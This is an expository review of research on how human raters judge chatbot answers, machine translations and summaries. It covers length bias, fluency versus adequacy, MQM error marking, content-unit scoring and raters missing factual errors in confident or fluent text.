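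How people respond to length also depends on the situation. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of people asking a chatbot about their health, participants often scanned long answers for the relevant parts. When asked about length, they still tended to say that they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. In *Fitting the Message to the Moment* (2025), people who received messages about managing stress that took their calendars into account engaged less when the messages felt lengthy. One participant skimmed the longer messages, and another had an old phone that sometimes cut them off. Someone looking for information can pick out the useful parts of a long answer, but doing so is much less appealing when the text arrives unrequested.

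If a user asks for one sentence and gets five paragraphs, a vote against that answer doesn't show a general dislike of length, because the answer ignored the request. Asking for short answers can also remove important content along with filler. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested chatbots with a stored note that the user prefers short answers. With the note, DeepSeek V4 Pro's median answer fell from 530 words to 152. The share of optional points it included dropped from 61% to 37%, and the share of critical points from 96% to 89%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cut its answers from 478 words to 84, and the share of critical points it included fell from 88% to 70%. A rater who prefers the longer of two such answers may have noticed that the shorter one leaves out something essential.

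The effect also depends on how much longer the longer answer is, so no single figure can describe it. Raters can easily miss a few extra words, but several hundred can become a burden, particularly if the question is simple. The raters of Indian-language answers preferred longer ones less strongly once the gap passed 100 words. Hu and colleagues describe a case where the question was whether a tweet was offensive. People preferred an answer of about 200 words to one of about 600, although GPT-4 chose the longer one.

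People also disagree about how much they want to read. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of answers where raters chose different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. Such disagreements made up 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people score each answer for helpfulness. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned each pair one or more of ten causes. Verbosity was the most common cause in both datasets, contributing to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

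In one of their examples, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer goes through factors such as style in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. A rater could reasonably prefer either answer, because some people want help thinking about the gift and others would be annoyed by a long reply.

These percentages mean that verbosity contributed to disagreement on about 15% of all pairs in MultiPref and 11% in HelpSteer2. The figures are rough because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with one another. Still, they suggest that the average effect of length could be near zero because some raters prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones, rather than because raters ignore length.

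## Fluency and length in judging translations and summaries

Long before chatbots, researchers asked people to judge machine translations and automatic summaries. A rater can check a translation against the original sentence and a summary against the original article, so it is easier to tell whether good writing or extra length has distracted raters from accuracy.

Translation researchers distinguish between adequacy and fluency. Adequacy is how well a translation keeps the meaning of the original, and fluency is how well it reads in the new language. Take the German sentence "Hartgekochte Eier halten sich im Kühlschrank etwa eine Woche", which means that hard-boiled eggs keep for about a week in the fridge. A translation program might produce either of these:

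- **Clumsy:** Hard boiled eggs hold themselves in the fridge circa one week.
- **Fluent:** Hard-boiled eggs keep for about a month in the fridge.

The clumsy version is adequate but the fluent one is wrong, and a reader who knows no German could not tell from the wording. In a real case from October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

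WMT, an annual conference that runs a translation contest, began in 2006 by having people rate adequacy and fluency separately. The two ratings were closely correlated, and in 2017 WMT made adequacy alone its official measure. Dropping fluency makes sense if the ratings were correlated because good translation programs tend to be good at both. But fluent writing may also make people think a translation is accurate, in which case the adequacy score partly measures fluency.

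### Trust after clumsy and misleading translations

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how clumsy wording and wrong meaning affect trust in a translation system. They showed 89 adults in the United States five translated news passages, presented as the work of one system. For each passage, participants rated their trust in the system, read a human translation and rated their trust again. The first three passages and the last were the same good translations for everyone. The fourth was another good translation for one group, a clumsy translation for the second, and a fluent translation with the wrong meaning for the third.

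Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation, but recovered with the next good passage. After the misleading translation, it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw only good translations. Participants' trust in the misleading passage itself hardly changed when they read the human translation that contradicted it (3.00 before and 3.11 after).

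They may not have noticed that the misleading passage contradicted the human translation. Martindale and Carpuat checked whether participants had understood the misleading passage, but not whether they had understood the human translation. The clumsy passage was also so hard to follow that half of the otherwise successful participants misread it, so they had good reason to distrust it. In addition, 57% of those who saw the misleading passage already had a positive view of machine translation, compared with 31% of those who saw the clumsy one. With only one passage of each kind, the study is fairly good evidence that readers penalize clumsy writing, but it doesn't show that they forgive errors of meaning once they understand them.

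*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that users who didn't know both languages relied too heavily on machine translations because they couldn't evaluate them, not because they were confident the translations were correct. They became more careful after experiencing the effects of errors during the study.

### The dispute over human parity

In 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. They meant that ratings of its translations did not differ significantly from ratings of human translations. Bilingual crowdworkers had scored isolated sentences from 0 to 100. Two other teams then re-examined the same translations.

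Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, recruited professional translators to choose between the human and the machine version, both for single sentences and for whole articles. Four translators judged adequacy with the Chinese text in front of them, and four others judged fluency from the English alone. Leaving out ties, they chose as follows:

| Judged | Unit | Chose human | Chose machine | Human share |
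|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| Adequacy | Article | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| Fluency | Article | 99 | 44 | 69% |

The translators had no significant preference when judging the adequacy of single sentences, which agrees with Microsoft's result, but they significantly preferred the human version in the other three comparisons. Some errors are visible only in a whole article. In one six-sentence article, the machine translated the same app's name in three different ways, each of which might have looked acceptable on its own.

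The human translations had their biggest advantage in fluency, so a rater who went by fluency alone would have been more likely to choose them. These results therefore don't fit the idea that fluent machine output misleads raters. Läubli and colleagues suggest that the adequacy raters, most of them native Chinese speakers, may have favored the machine translations because they followed the Chinese more literally. If so, seeing the source text biased these raters toward the machine translations.

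In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues noticed that half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, which could make it easier for a machine to translate. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers, who could see the neighboring sentences, ranked the human translation, Microsoft's and one from Google Translate. The team calculated strength scores from the rankings, much as the Bradley-Terry model does. The human translation scored significantly higher than Microsoft's on text originally written in Chinese (1.94 against 1.20), but Microsoft's scored slightly, though not significantly, higher on text originally written in English.

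On the originally Chinese text, the professionals rated the human translation 1.05 points higher than Microsoft's, while the researchers rated it only 0.38 points higher, which was not a significant difference. The professionals also agreed with each other more often, though agreement was low in both groups. Their kappa was 0.25, compared with 0.13 for the researchers, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. There were only two professionals, and one was a native English speaker, so the differences between the groups could come from individual judgment or native language rather than training.

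*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), by Läubli, Toral and others, advises evaluators to hire professional translators as raters, show them whole documents and ask about fluency as well as adequacy.

### How marking errors produces a score

A rater who chooses between the two egg translations has to decide privately how much clumsiness matters compared with a wrong fact. Error marking makes this decision explicit. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used a version called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Professional translators highlighted each error and recorded its type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and its severity. A major error may mislead or confuse the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but doesn't cost any meaning. Each error then adds points:

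| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation | 0.1 |
| Text too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |

A rater marks at most five errors in each segment, which is usually a sentence or two, and the raters' totals are then averaged. Zero is a perfect score and 25 is the worst. Suppose that three translators mark the egg sentences:

| Rater | Clumsy version | Points | Fluent version | Points |
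|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "hold themselves" and "circa one week" minor, hyphen missing | 2.1 | "month" major | 5 |
| 2 | "hold themselves" major, "circa one week" minor, hyphen missing | 6.1 | "month" major | 5 |
| 3 | "hold themselves" minor | 1 | "month" major | 5 |
| Average | | 3.1 | | 5 |

The clumsy version wins, even though the raters disagree about it and found more errors in it. This result depends on the weights. If major errors counted as one point, like minor ones, the clumsy version would get 1.7 penalty points and the fluent one 1.0. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems.

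### Professionals and crowdworkers rank translations differently

Freitag and colleagues had professionals mark errors in ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. Most of the sets came from the best machines in WMT's 2020 contest, but three of the German sets and two of the English ones were human work. The researchers also had crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals rate the same translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6. The human translations ranked as follows, with 1 being the best:

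| Human translation | WMT | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German, paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| English B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, whichever rating method they used. Linguists had produced the paraphrased German version by rewording an existing translation as much as possible. WMT ranked it last, and Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because such translations are easier to rate. However, WMT's raters for German were a mix of researchers and translators rather than crowdworkers, and the crowdworkers who did rate this version ranked it in the middle.

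English B ranked last of the nine sets that WMT rated. The raters were crowdworkers, but WMT showed them another human translation instead of the Chinese original. Anyone comparing two English texts is likely to mark down a correct translation that is worded differently, so the low rank may be due more to the task than to the raters.

The two groups of professionals produced similar rankings with and without error marking, which suggests that the choice of raters mattered more than the method. But three professionals rated each segment, compared with only one crowdworker, so chance also affected the professionals' averages less. The crowdworkers' average scores for the ten English sets were all between 4.83 and 5.11, close enough for small random differences to change the order.

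In the German machine translations, accuracy errors made up 62% of the error points and fluency errors 13%, so a rater who focused on fluency would have missed most of what was wrong. The machines had 3.3 times as many accuracy error points as the two ordinary human translations, but only 2.1 times as many fluency error points. Judging by fluency alone would therefore have correctly ranked the human translations above the machines but understated the gap.

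MQM also counts added content as an error, so a translation can't score better by being longer than its source requires. Human translators received more penalty points for additions than the machines did. Freitag and colleagues think the translators may have added words to make the text read better.

### Error marking in 2025 and 2026

Recent translation evaluations have kept error marking and tried to make it simpler and more reliable. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a newer method, error span annotation, in which raters mark each error's location and severity but don't have to name its type. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe a Google program that predicts human scores from both the older method and the newer one. They entered it in WMT's 2025 evaluation task.

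Human error markings still vary a good deal. Agreement between pairs of professional raters in Freitag and colleagues' study was about 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023). This was better than with simple rating scales. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that human annotators had an F1 score of 47% for locating errors in WMT's 2025 task, while the best automatic annotators, all based on language models, scored 9% to 13%. F1 falls both when a judge misses errors and when it marks correct text. In *North Small Translate*, training a model on human error labels alone improved it only slightly, and the developers suspect that inconsistent labels were the reason.

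Language models may still help people who mark errors. In research reviewed in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, people who revised automatic markings caught errors that would otherwise have been missed and took up to 12% less time than when starting from scratch. They might also accept some wrong suggestions, so it would be worth testing them with deliberately false ones. Marking two translations of the same text side by side made raters more consistent and better at recognizing when the two were equally good. This method lets raters compare the translations directly while recording the errors in each.

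### Adjusting preferences for summary length

Length is part of the task in summarization, because a summary has to leave things out. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the largest model's summaries to the original posters' about 70% of the time. But the model had learned to write longer summaries than the posters did, even though the researchers had limited the human summaries in the training data to 24 to 48 tokens.

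To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the choices, much as LMSYS later did for the Arena votes. They measured the difference in length as the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths, which is zero when the summaries are equally long. At equal lengths, the model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

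Stiennon and colleagues also compared summaries by the same model, so that differences between strong and weak writers could not affect the result. Raters chose the longer summary 54% to 57% of the time for Reddit posts and 62% of the time for news articles. The Reddit figures are close to the roughly 55% estimated for equally strong chatbots on the Arena, and both may partly reflect differences in content.

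The ratings of news summaries show how much a preference for length can reflect a preference for content. Raters gave human-written summaries an average of 5.54 on a 7-point scale, but gave 6.23 to a "summary" that was just the first three sentences of the article. The three sentences averaged 475 characters, compared with 314 for the human summaries, and each extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.34 points higher. At that rate, the 161-character difference accounts for 1.61 × 0.34, or 0.55 points, of the three sentences' 0.69-point lead.

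The researchers then looked at 20 cases in which a rater had scored the three sentences at least three points higher than the human summary. The human summary left out a key point in 13 of these cases and included information that was not in the article in ten. The raters had good reasons for their choices, at least in these cases. The human summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline.

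Raters also accepted cuts that improved a text. Stiennon and colleagues asked some raters to improve summaries and others to compare the edited versions with the originals. The second group preferred the edited version 76% of the time when it was shorter and 89% when it was longer. The gap may reflect a bias toward length, but adding a missing fact may also improve a summary more than removing a few words does. The reward models trained on people's choices scored the shorter edits above the originals no more than 66% of the time.

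In another comparison, raters had to weigh accuracy against coverage in two summaries of a woman's post about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. One summary wrongly said that she was having doubts about trying on dresses, while the other was accurate but missed the general point of her post. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The four may have noticed the error and still preferred that summary, because the other also had a serious fault.

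### Counting content units

Researchers can measure how much important content a summary includes instead of asking raters for an overall opinion. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) broke human-written reference summaries into single facts, which they call atomic content units. Suppose a reference summary says, "A fire closed the Mill Street bakery on Monday, but nobody was hurt." Its units might be that a fire closed the bakery, that the bakery is on Mill Street, that this happened on Monday and that nobody was hurt. Crowdworkers then checked whether each unit appeared in the summary being scored.

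A summary that copied the whole article would contain every unit, so Liu and colleagues also used a score with a penalty for length:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{units found}}{\text{units in reference}} \times e^{\min\left(0,\ \frac{1-L}{\alpha}\right)}$$

*L* is the summary's length divided by the reference's, and a smaller α makes the penalty stronger. The bakery reference has 13 words and four units. A 26-word summary with three of the units starts at 0.75. If α is 2, the penalty multiplies this by e<sup>–0.5</sup>, or 0.61, which gives 0.45. A 13-word summary with only two units isn't penalized, so it scores 0.50 and ranks higher. Without the penalty it would rank lower, so the choice of α can decide which summary ranks higher.

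Liu and colleagues compared this method with three kinds of rating on a 5-point scale, using summaries that 12 systems wrote of 100 news articles. In one kind of rating, raters never saw the article.

| What raters did | Correlation with length | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the summary without the article | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Rated the summary with the article | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Rated its similarity to the reference | –0.55 | 0.27 |
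| Counted units, with the length penalty | –0.30 | 0.76 |

The correlations are between the systems' average scores and the average length of their summaries. On the agreement measure, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The 0.76 for counting units comes from a larger set of summaries.

Having the article made surprisingly little difference. The systems' scores with and without it correlated at 0.93, while scores with the article barely correlated with the penalized unit count (–0.09). In a small check of four raters, a rater's score without the article predicted their own score with it better than other raters' scores with it did. Raters seem to have applied a general idea of what a good summary looks like, whether or not they could check the content.

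This is some of the best evidence that raters may not use a source text even when they have one, but it is weaker evidence of length bias. The penalized score has little connection with length partly because Liu and colleagues chose α to remove that connection. Without the penalty, their published scores for the 12 systems correlate with average length at about 0.76, so the longer summaries generally contained more of the reference content. Raters who preferred them may have wanted that content.

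Length also can't explain the ratings of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Its summaries averaged 69.5 words, the same as those of an older system called BART. Raters who had the article scored GPT-3's summaries 3.76 and BART's 3.52, although GPT-3's contained 27% of the units and BART's 37%. Raters may have liked GPT-3's style, or GPT-3 may have picked out different but equally useful facts. The reference summaries are also a doubtful standard, because raters scored them lowest of all and they come from the same collection of news highlights in which Stiennon and colleagues found missing and unsupported information.

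Later work has questioned the units themselves. *QAPyramid* (2024) argues that they lack a systematic definition, so annotators divide the same summary differently. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) found that people judged units written by a language model to be about as good as those written by humans. The human-written units still worked substantially better for scoring individual summaries of shorter texts, so the judges may not have noticed everything that makes a unit useful.

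### What carries over to open-ended chat

A source text determines what belongs in a translation. If the fuller egg answer were a translation of the short one, its advice to refrigerate the eggs within two hours would be an error of addition, but in a chat that advice may be the most useful part of the answer. Someone has to decide what a complete chat answer includes, because no source text determines it.

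Researchers can make that decision before raters see any answers by listing the points a good answer should include, as the study of chatbots told to be brief did with its critical and optional points. Counting these points would keep the padded egg answer from gaining by its length. But if the list contained only the storage time, the short, padded and fuller answers would all get the same score, and if it also contained the refrigeration advice, the fuller one would score highest. Raters might agree almost perfectly on which points are present, but the choice of points would still be a matter of opinion. The count also needs a separate check for false statements, because a plain unit score doesn't fall when a text adds something untrue.

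Raters can mark errors in a chatbot's factual claims and rate each error's severity by the harm it could do. But a translator finds most errors by comparing two texts, while someone judging the incorrect answer about eggs has to look up how long eggs keep and what boiling does to the shell. A longer answer usually has more claims to look up. Marking is also less suited to omissions, since two raters can reasonably disagree about whether an answer needed to mention the fridge.

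Length adjustments from summarization are easy to apply to chat, but the results are harder to interpret. A summarization contest can set a maximum length, as the older DUC contests did, and compare how well systems use the space, but no single limit would suit every chat question.

Researchers could easily adapt for chatbot answers the test in which raters judged summaries without seeing the article. They could show one group two answers without the question, and another group the same answers with it. If both groups made nearly the same choices, raters would probably be relying on general features such as length and polish. An answer often reveals its question, so the test would work best with pairs in which one answer is well written but doesn't address the question.

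## Factual errors that raters miss in fluent, confident and long answers

When a rater with no source text to check against picks a chatbot answer containing a false statement, the rater may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and preferred the answer anyway.

Suppose Anna and Ben both prefer the wrong egg answer, which gives a storage time of three weeks, to the short one. Anna doesn't know how long eggs keep, and she believes the explanation about the shell. Ben knows that a week is right, but he finds the six-word answer too curt and likes the tip about eating peeled eggs soon. Their votes look the same. If someone showed them a food safety page, Anna would probably change her vote and Ben would not, because he already knew the right storage time.

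Researchers could test for this difference by recording a rater's vote, pointing out the error and asking the rater to vote again. Studies more often record a single choice or rating, like the Arena votes that Li and colleagues analyzed, so they can't distinguish Anna from Ben.

In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on chatbots that organizations offer to the public. They distinguish three responses to hallucinations, or false information that a chatbot makes up: skepticism (recognizing that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (checking it against other sources) and reliance (using it in a decision). They say that existing research often confuses the three. A customer can doubt an answer and still act on it because checking is too much trouble. Researchers therefore can't conclude from low trust in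 a questionnaire that people avoided an error, or from reliance that they believed it.

### Hits and false alarms

Counting missed errors isn't enough to show what polish does to a rater's judgment. Suppose that raters read 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, and flag every answer they think is wrong. Flagging a wrong answer is a hit, and flagging a correct one is a false alarm. Polish could reduce the number of hits in two ways:

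| Answers | Hits | False alarms | Ability to tell right from wrong (*d′*) | Reluctance to flag (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70 | 20 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Polished, if polish hides errors | 50 | 38 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Polished, if polish makes raters more accepting | 50 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the two responses. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false alarm rate, the formulas are:

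$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about –1. Someone who flags correct and wrong answers equally often has a *d′* of 0, however many answers they flag.

Polish could make raters miss more errors in two ways, and a study that uses only wrong answers can't distinguish them. If polish hides errors, correct and wrong answers look more alike, so raters who are as suspicious as before flag more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. If polish makes raters more accepting, they flag fewer answers of both kinds but can still tell the two apart as well as before. In either case, raters might catch, for example, 50 wrong answers instead of 70.

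The difference affects how many answers raters judge correctly. Suppose that 90 of every 100 answers are correct. Raters would judge 79 correctly if the answers were plain. If polish made raters more accepting, they would judge 88 correctly, because they would reject fewer correct answers, but they would miss half the errors instead of 30%. That might be a good trade for recipes but a terrible one for drug doses. If polish hid errors, raters would judge only 61 correctly.

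If raters accept polished answers more readily, this harms pairwise comparisons mainly when one answer is more polished than the other. When both are equally polished, the rater is equally lenient with both, and an error still counts against the answer that contains it. If polish made raters less able to spot errors, it would do harm even between two equally polished answers, which are what most chatbots now produce.

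### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how errors affect people's ratings and how a confident tone affects the errors people find. Crowdworkers scored the overall quality of texts written by language models and judged whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition, going off topic and refusing a reasonable request. A false statement counted as a factual error regardless of what the request had been.

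They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. The scores reflected most kinds of error but underrepresented false statements and inconsistencies. This resembles Ben's vote, because the texts still scored fairly well even though crowdworkers had marked the errors. But people may read less closely when they give an overall score than when they work through a list of possible errors, so some of the people who gave the scores may not have noticed anything wrong.

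In a further experiment, the researchers instructed language models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they knew it well. Crowdworkers preferred the more assertive texts. The researchers also checked texts for errors themselves, more carefully than the crowdworkers could. The crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did and were less likely to spot errors in assertive texts.

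Suppose that 20 of every 100 texts are wrong. At the rates in the table of hits and false alarms, raters would flag 30 of 100 plain texts. If polish made errors harder to recognize, they would flag 40 of 100 polished texts, because the added false alarms would outnumber the lost hits. If polish made raters more accepting, they would flag only 16. A confident tone that leads people to mark fewer errors therefore probably makes them more accepting. It might also make errors harder to recognize, and only separate hit and false alarm rates for each tone could rule that out. The researchers' own markings are also an imperfect standard, since they knew what the experiment was testing and this could have influenced how they judged borderline cases.

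A confident tone can raise or lower people's trust in a chatbot. In an Aalborg University study, 24 participants used a chatbot that expressed different levels of confidence. They rated its confident answers as more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source of information. But some became skeptical when it sounded too sure of itself, especially if it couldn't support its claims, and one said this made them lose trust immediately. Others thought it sounded honest when it admitted uncertainty. The study is too small to show how common each reaction is, but it suggests that the average effect of confidence will hide some people who respond in the opposite way.

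### Factual errors against short or ungrammatical answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether raters would choose a false answer over a correct one that was shorter or badly written. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 questions. For one version, the researchers asked for a correct answer of about 100 words. For another, they asked for the same length but with one minor factual error, such as a made-up name or a wrong number. Other versions contained several errors, were about half as long, or had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Crowdworkers and a group of experts compared the versions in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo scores with an average of 1000. The table gives seven of the 12 versions:

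| Version | Words | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 50 | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 100 | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 100 | 1015 | 1108 |
| One minor factual error | 100 | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 100 | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 100 | 1025 | 892 |

The crowdworkers scored the long answer with several major errors 55 points above the short correct one. Ignoring ties, this means they would choose the long answer about 58% of the time, compared with about 31% for the experts.

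The result for grammar is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Crowdworkers scored the answer with major errors only ten points above the correct but ungrammatical one, close to an even split, and slightly below the misspelled one. They seem to have treated several major errors and some bad grammar as about equally serious. That is still a poor result, because correcting a false fact is harder for a reader than ignoring a grammar mistake.

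Major errors lowered an answer's score by only 66 points among crowdworkers, compared with 270 among experts. Random clicking doesn't explain this difference. It would have pushed all the crowdworkers' scores toward 1000, but the gap between the long and short correct answers was almost as large among crowdworkers (121 points) as among experts (133 points). One likely reason for the difference is that anyone can see at a glance which answer is longer, whereas finding an error takes careful reading and some knowledge. The short answers also contained less information, so the preference for longer ones isn't all length bias.

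The experts barely penalized a single minor error either. It lowered an answer's score by 25 points, so the correct version would win about 54% of the time. A wrong date in a 100-word answer may be hard to spot or seem too trivial to decide the vote.

Wu and Aji then asked raters to judge factual accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. This substantially improved language models' judgments of accuracy, but it did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments. If the crowdworkers had noticed the errors and decided to overlook them, they should have marked the wrong answers down when asked about accuracy alone. They probably didn't notice the errors, at least in these answers.

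In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller open models to imitate ChatGPT from examples of its output, then asked crowdworkers to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The models had learned to write confident, well-organized answers, but on automatic tests of factual knowledge and other skills, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless their training examples had covered the task thoroughly.

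The study shows that people's ratings on a general set of requests can make a weak model look almost as good as a strong one. It doesn't prove that the crowdworkers overlooked errors in the answers they read, because the automatic tests used different questions and the copies may have written good answers to the everyday requests in the human comparison. Starting from a larger and more capable model improved the copies, but adding more examples of ChatGPT's output helped little.

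### Programmers reading wrong answers

Crowdworkers may miss errors because they don't know the subject, so it helps to look at people who do. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and judged 77% of them verbose. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time, but people trust it* (2024) misreports the 77% as how much wordier the answers were than human ones.

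Twelve programmers then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, often because it was comprehensive and well written, and overlooked its incorrect information 39% of the time. They usually recognized obvious errors, but often missed errors, or underestimated how serious they were, when checking would have required running the code or looking something up.

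The study also includes a case closer to Ben's. Two of the 12 programmers preferred an answer with an obvious error, but they had also marked it as correct, so even they may not have noticed the error or may have thought it didn't affect the solution.

The programmers preferred the human answer about two-thirds of the time, so good writing didn't generally outweigh the errors. With only 12 participants, the 39% figure could easily have been quite different in another group.

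The 52% error rate is out of date, because it describes a 2023 chatbot and programmers now use far more capable systems, many of which can run the code before answering. The finding about which errors people miss is more likely to hold, because it depends on what a reader can check by eye. If newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, most of the remaining errors may be the kind these programmers failed to find.

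### Longer explanations

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) distinguished people's confidence in answers from their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants saw a question and a language model's answer with an explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Some questions were multiple choice and others needed a short written answer. With the models' default explanations, participants overestimated how often the answers were right.

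When the researchers then varied the explanations, longer ones made participants more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This is unusually direct evidence of an effect of length, because participants were estimating only whether the answer was correct. Liking detail or a friendly tone would give them no reason to raise that estimate.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people distinguished correct answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. In the table of hits and false alarms, the plain answers correspond to an AUC of about 0.8 and the polished answers with hidden errors to about 0.6. Steyvers's participants did only slightly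 better than guessing, and longer explanations didn't help them.

In signal detection terms, the longer explanations made people more willing to accept answers. Their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones was already so low that it couldn't fall much further. The result might be different for questions where people know enough to test the reasoning. For example, a long explanation of how to split a restaurant bill gives the reader more steps in which to find a mistake.

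Language models calculate a probability for each possible answer, which gives some indication of how likely the model is to be right. When the study's researchers changed the explanations to express low, medium or high confidence in line with these probabilities, participants estimated more accurately how often the models were right and became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A confident tone can therefore help readers if it accompanies correct answers more often than wrong ones. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, however, an instruction determined the tone, so raters could learn very little about accuracy from it.

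### Eloquent falsehoods and curt facts

If raters miss errors only because they lack knowledge, readers who know the subject should mark down a false answer however well it reads. *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), an experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, tested such readers, all of whom had passed a knowledge quiz. The researchers varied the chatbot's fluency independently of whether its answers contained false information.

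According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. At first this seems to mean that they ignored the errors, but that isn't the only way to get such a result. Suppose that false content lowers a rating by one point out of seven, and that eloquence raises it by one:

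| Chatbot | Correct information | False information |
|---|---|---|
| Curt | 5 | 4 |
| Eloquent | 6 | 5 |

The eloquent chatbot with false information and the curt one with correct information both get a 5, although readers noticed and penalized the errors. The two would also get equal ratings if neither fluency nor accuracy mattered and all four versions got a 5. The university's headline, that fluent language makes the inaccurate chatbot as credible as the accurate one, better fits the pattern in the table. In that case, fluency can make up for errors even when readers notice them.

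This makes the experiment important for anyone who uses human ratings to choose between chatbots. In Wu and Aji's study, crowdworkers preferred long, false answers probably because they couldn't spot the errors. Knowledgeable readers should do better, as the experts in that study did. The Radboud result suggests that even knowledgeable readers may give a chatbot so much credit for its style that an overall rating no longer reflects its accuracy. If they rated a correct, eloquent chatbot higher than an incorrect, eloquent one, accuracy would still have had some effect on the rating.

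The quiz makes ignorance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't prove that every reader recognized every falsehood. People don't always use what they know while reading, particularly when a text reads smoothly. The next section discusses why fluency can make a claim seem true. Without a separate question about errors, we can't tell whether a high rating came from someone like Anna, who knew the facts but didn't recall them, or from someone like Ben.

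A curt answer is usually shorter than an eloquent one and can seem unfriendly, so readers may have marked it down for its length or manner, not only for being less fluent. People were also rating chatbots rather than choosing between two answers side by side. Style and accuracy could carry different weight in a pairwise comparison, where a contradiction between the answers can alert the rater to an error.

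### Friendly and polite chatbots

Friendliness can increase trust much as fluency can. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help*, the 477 participants used a fake health assistant that gave some false information, including a claim that ginger could work better than chemotherapy against cancer. One version made small talk, remembered details about the user and displayed its words gradually, while another gave instant, impersonal replies.

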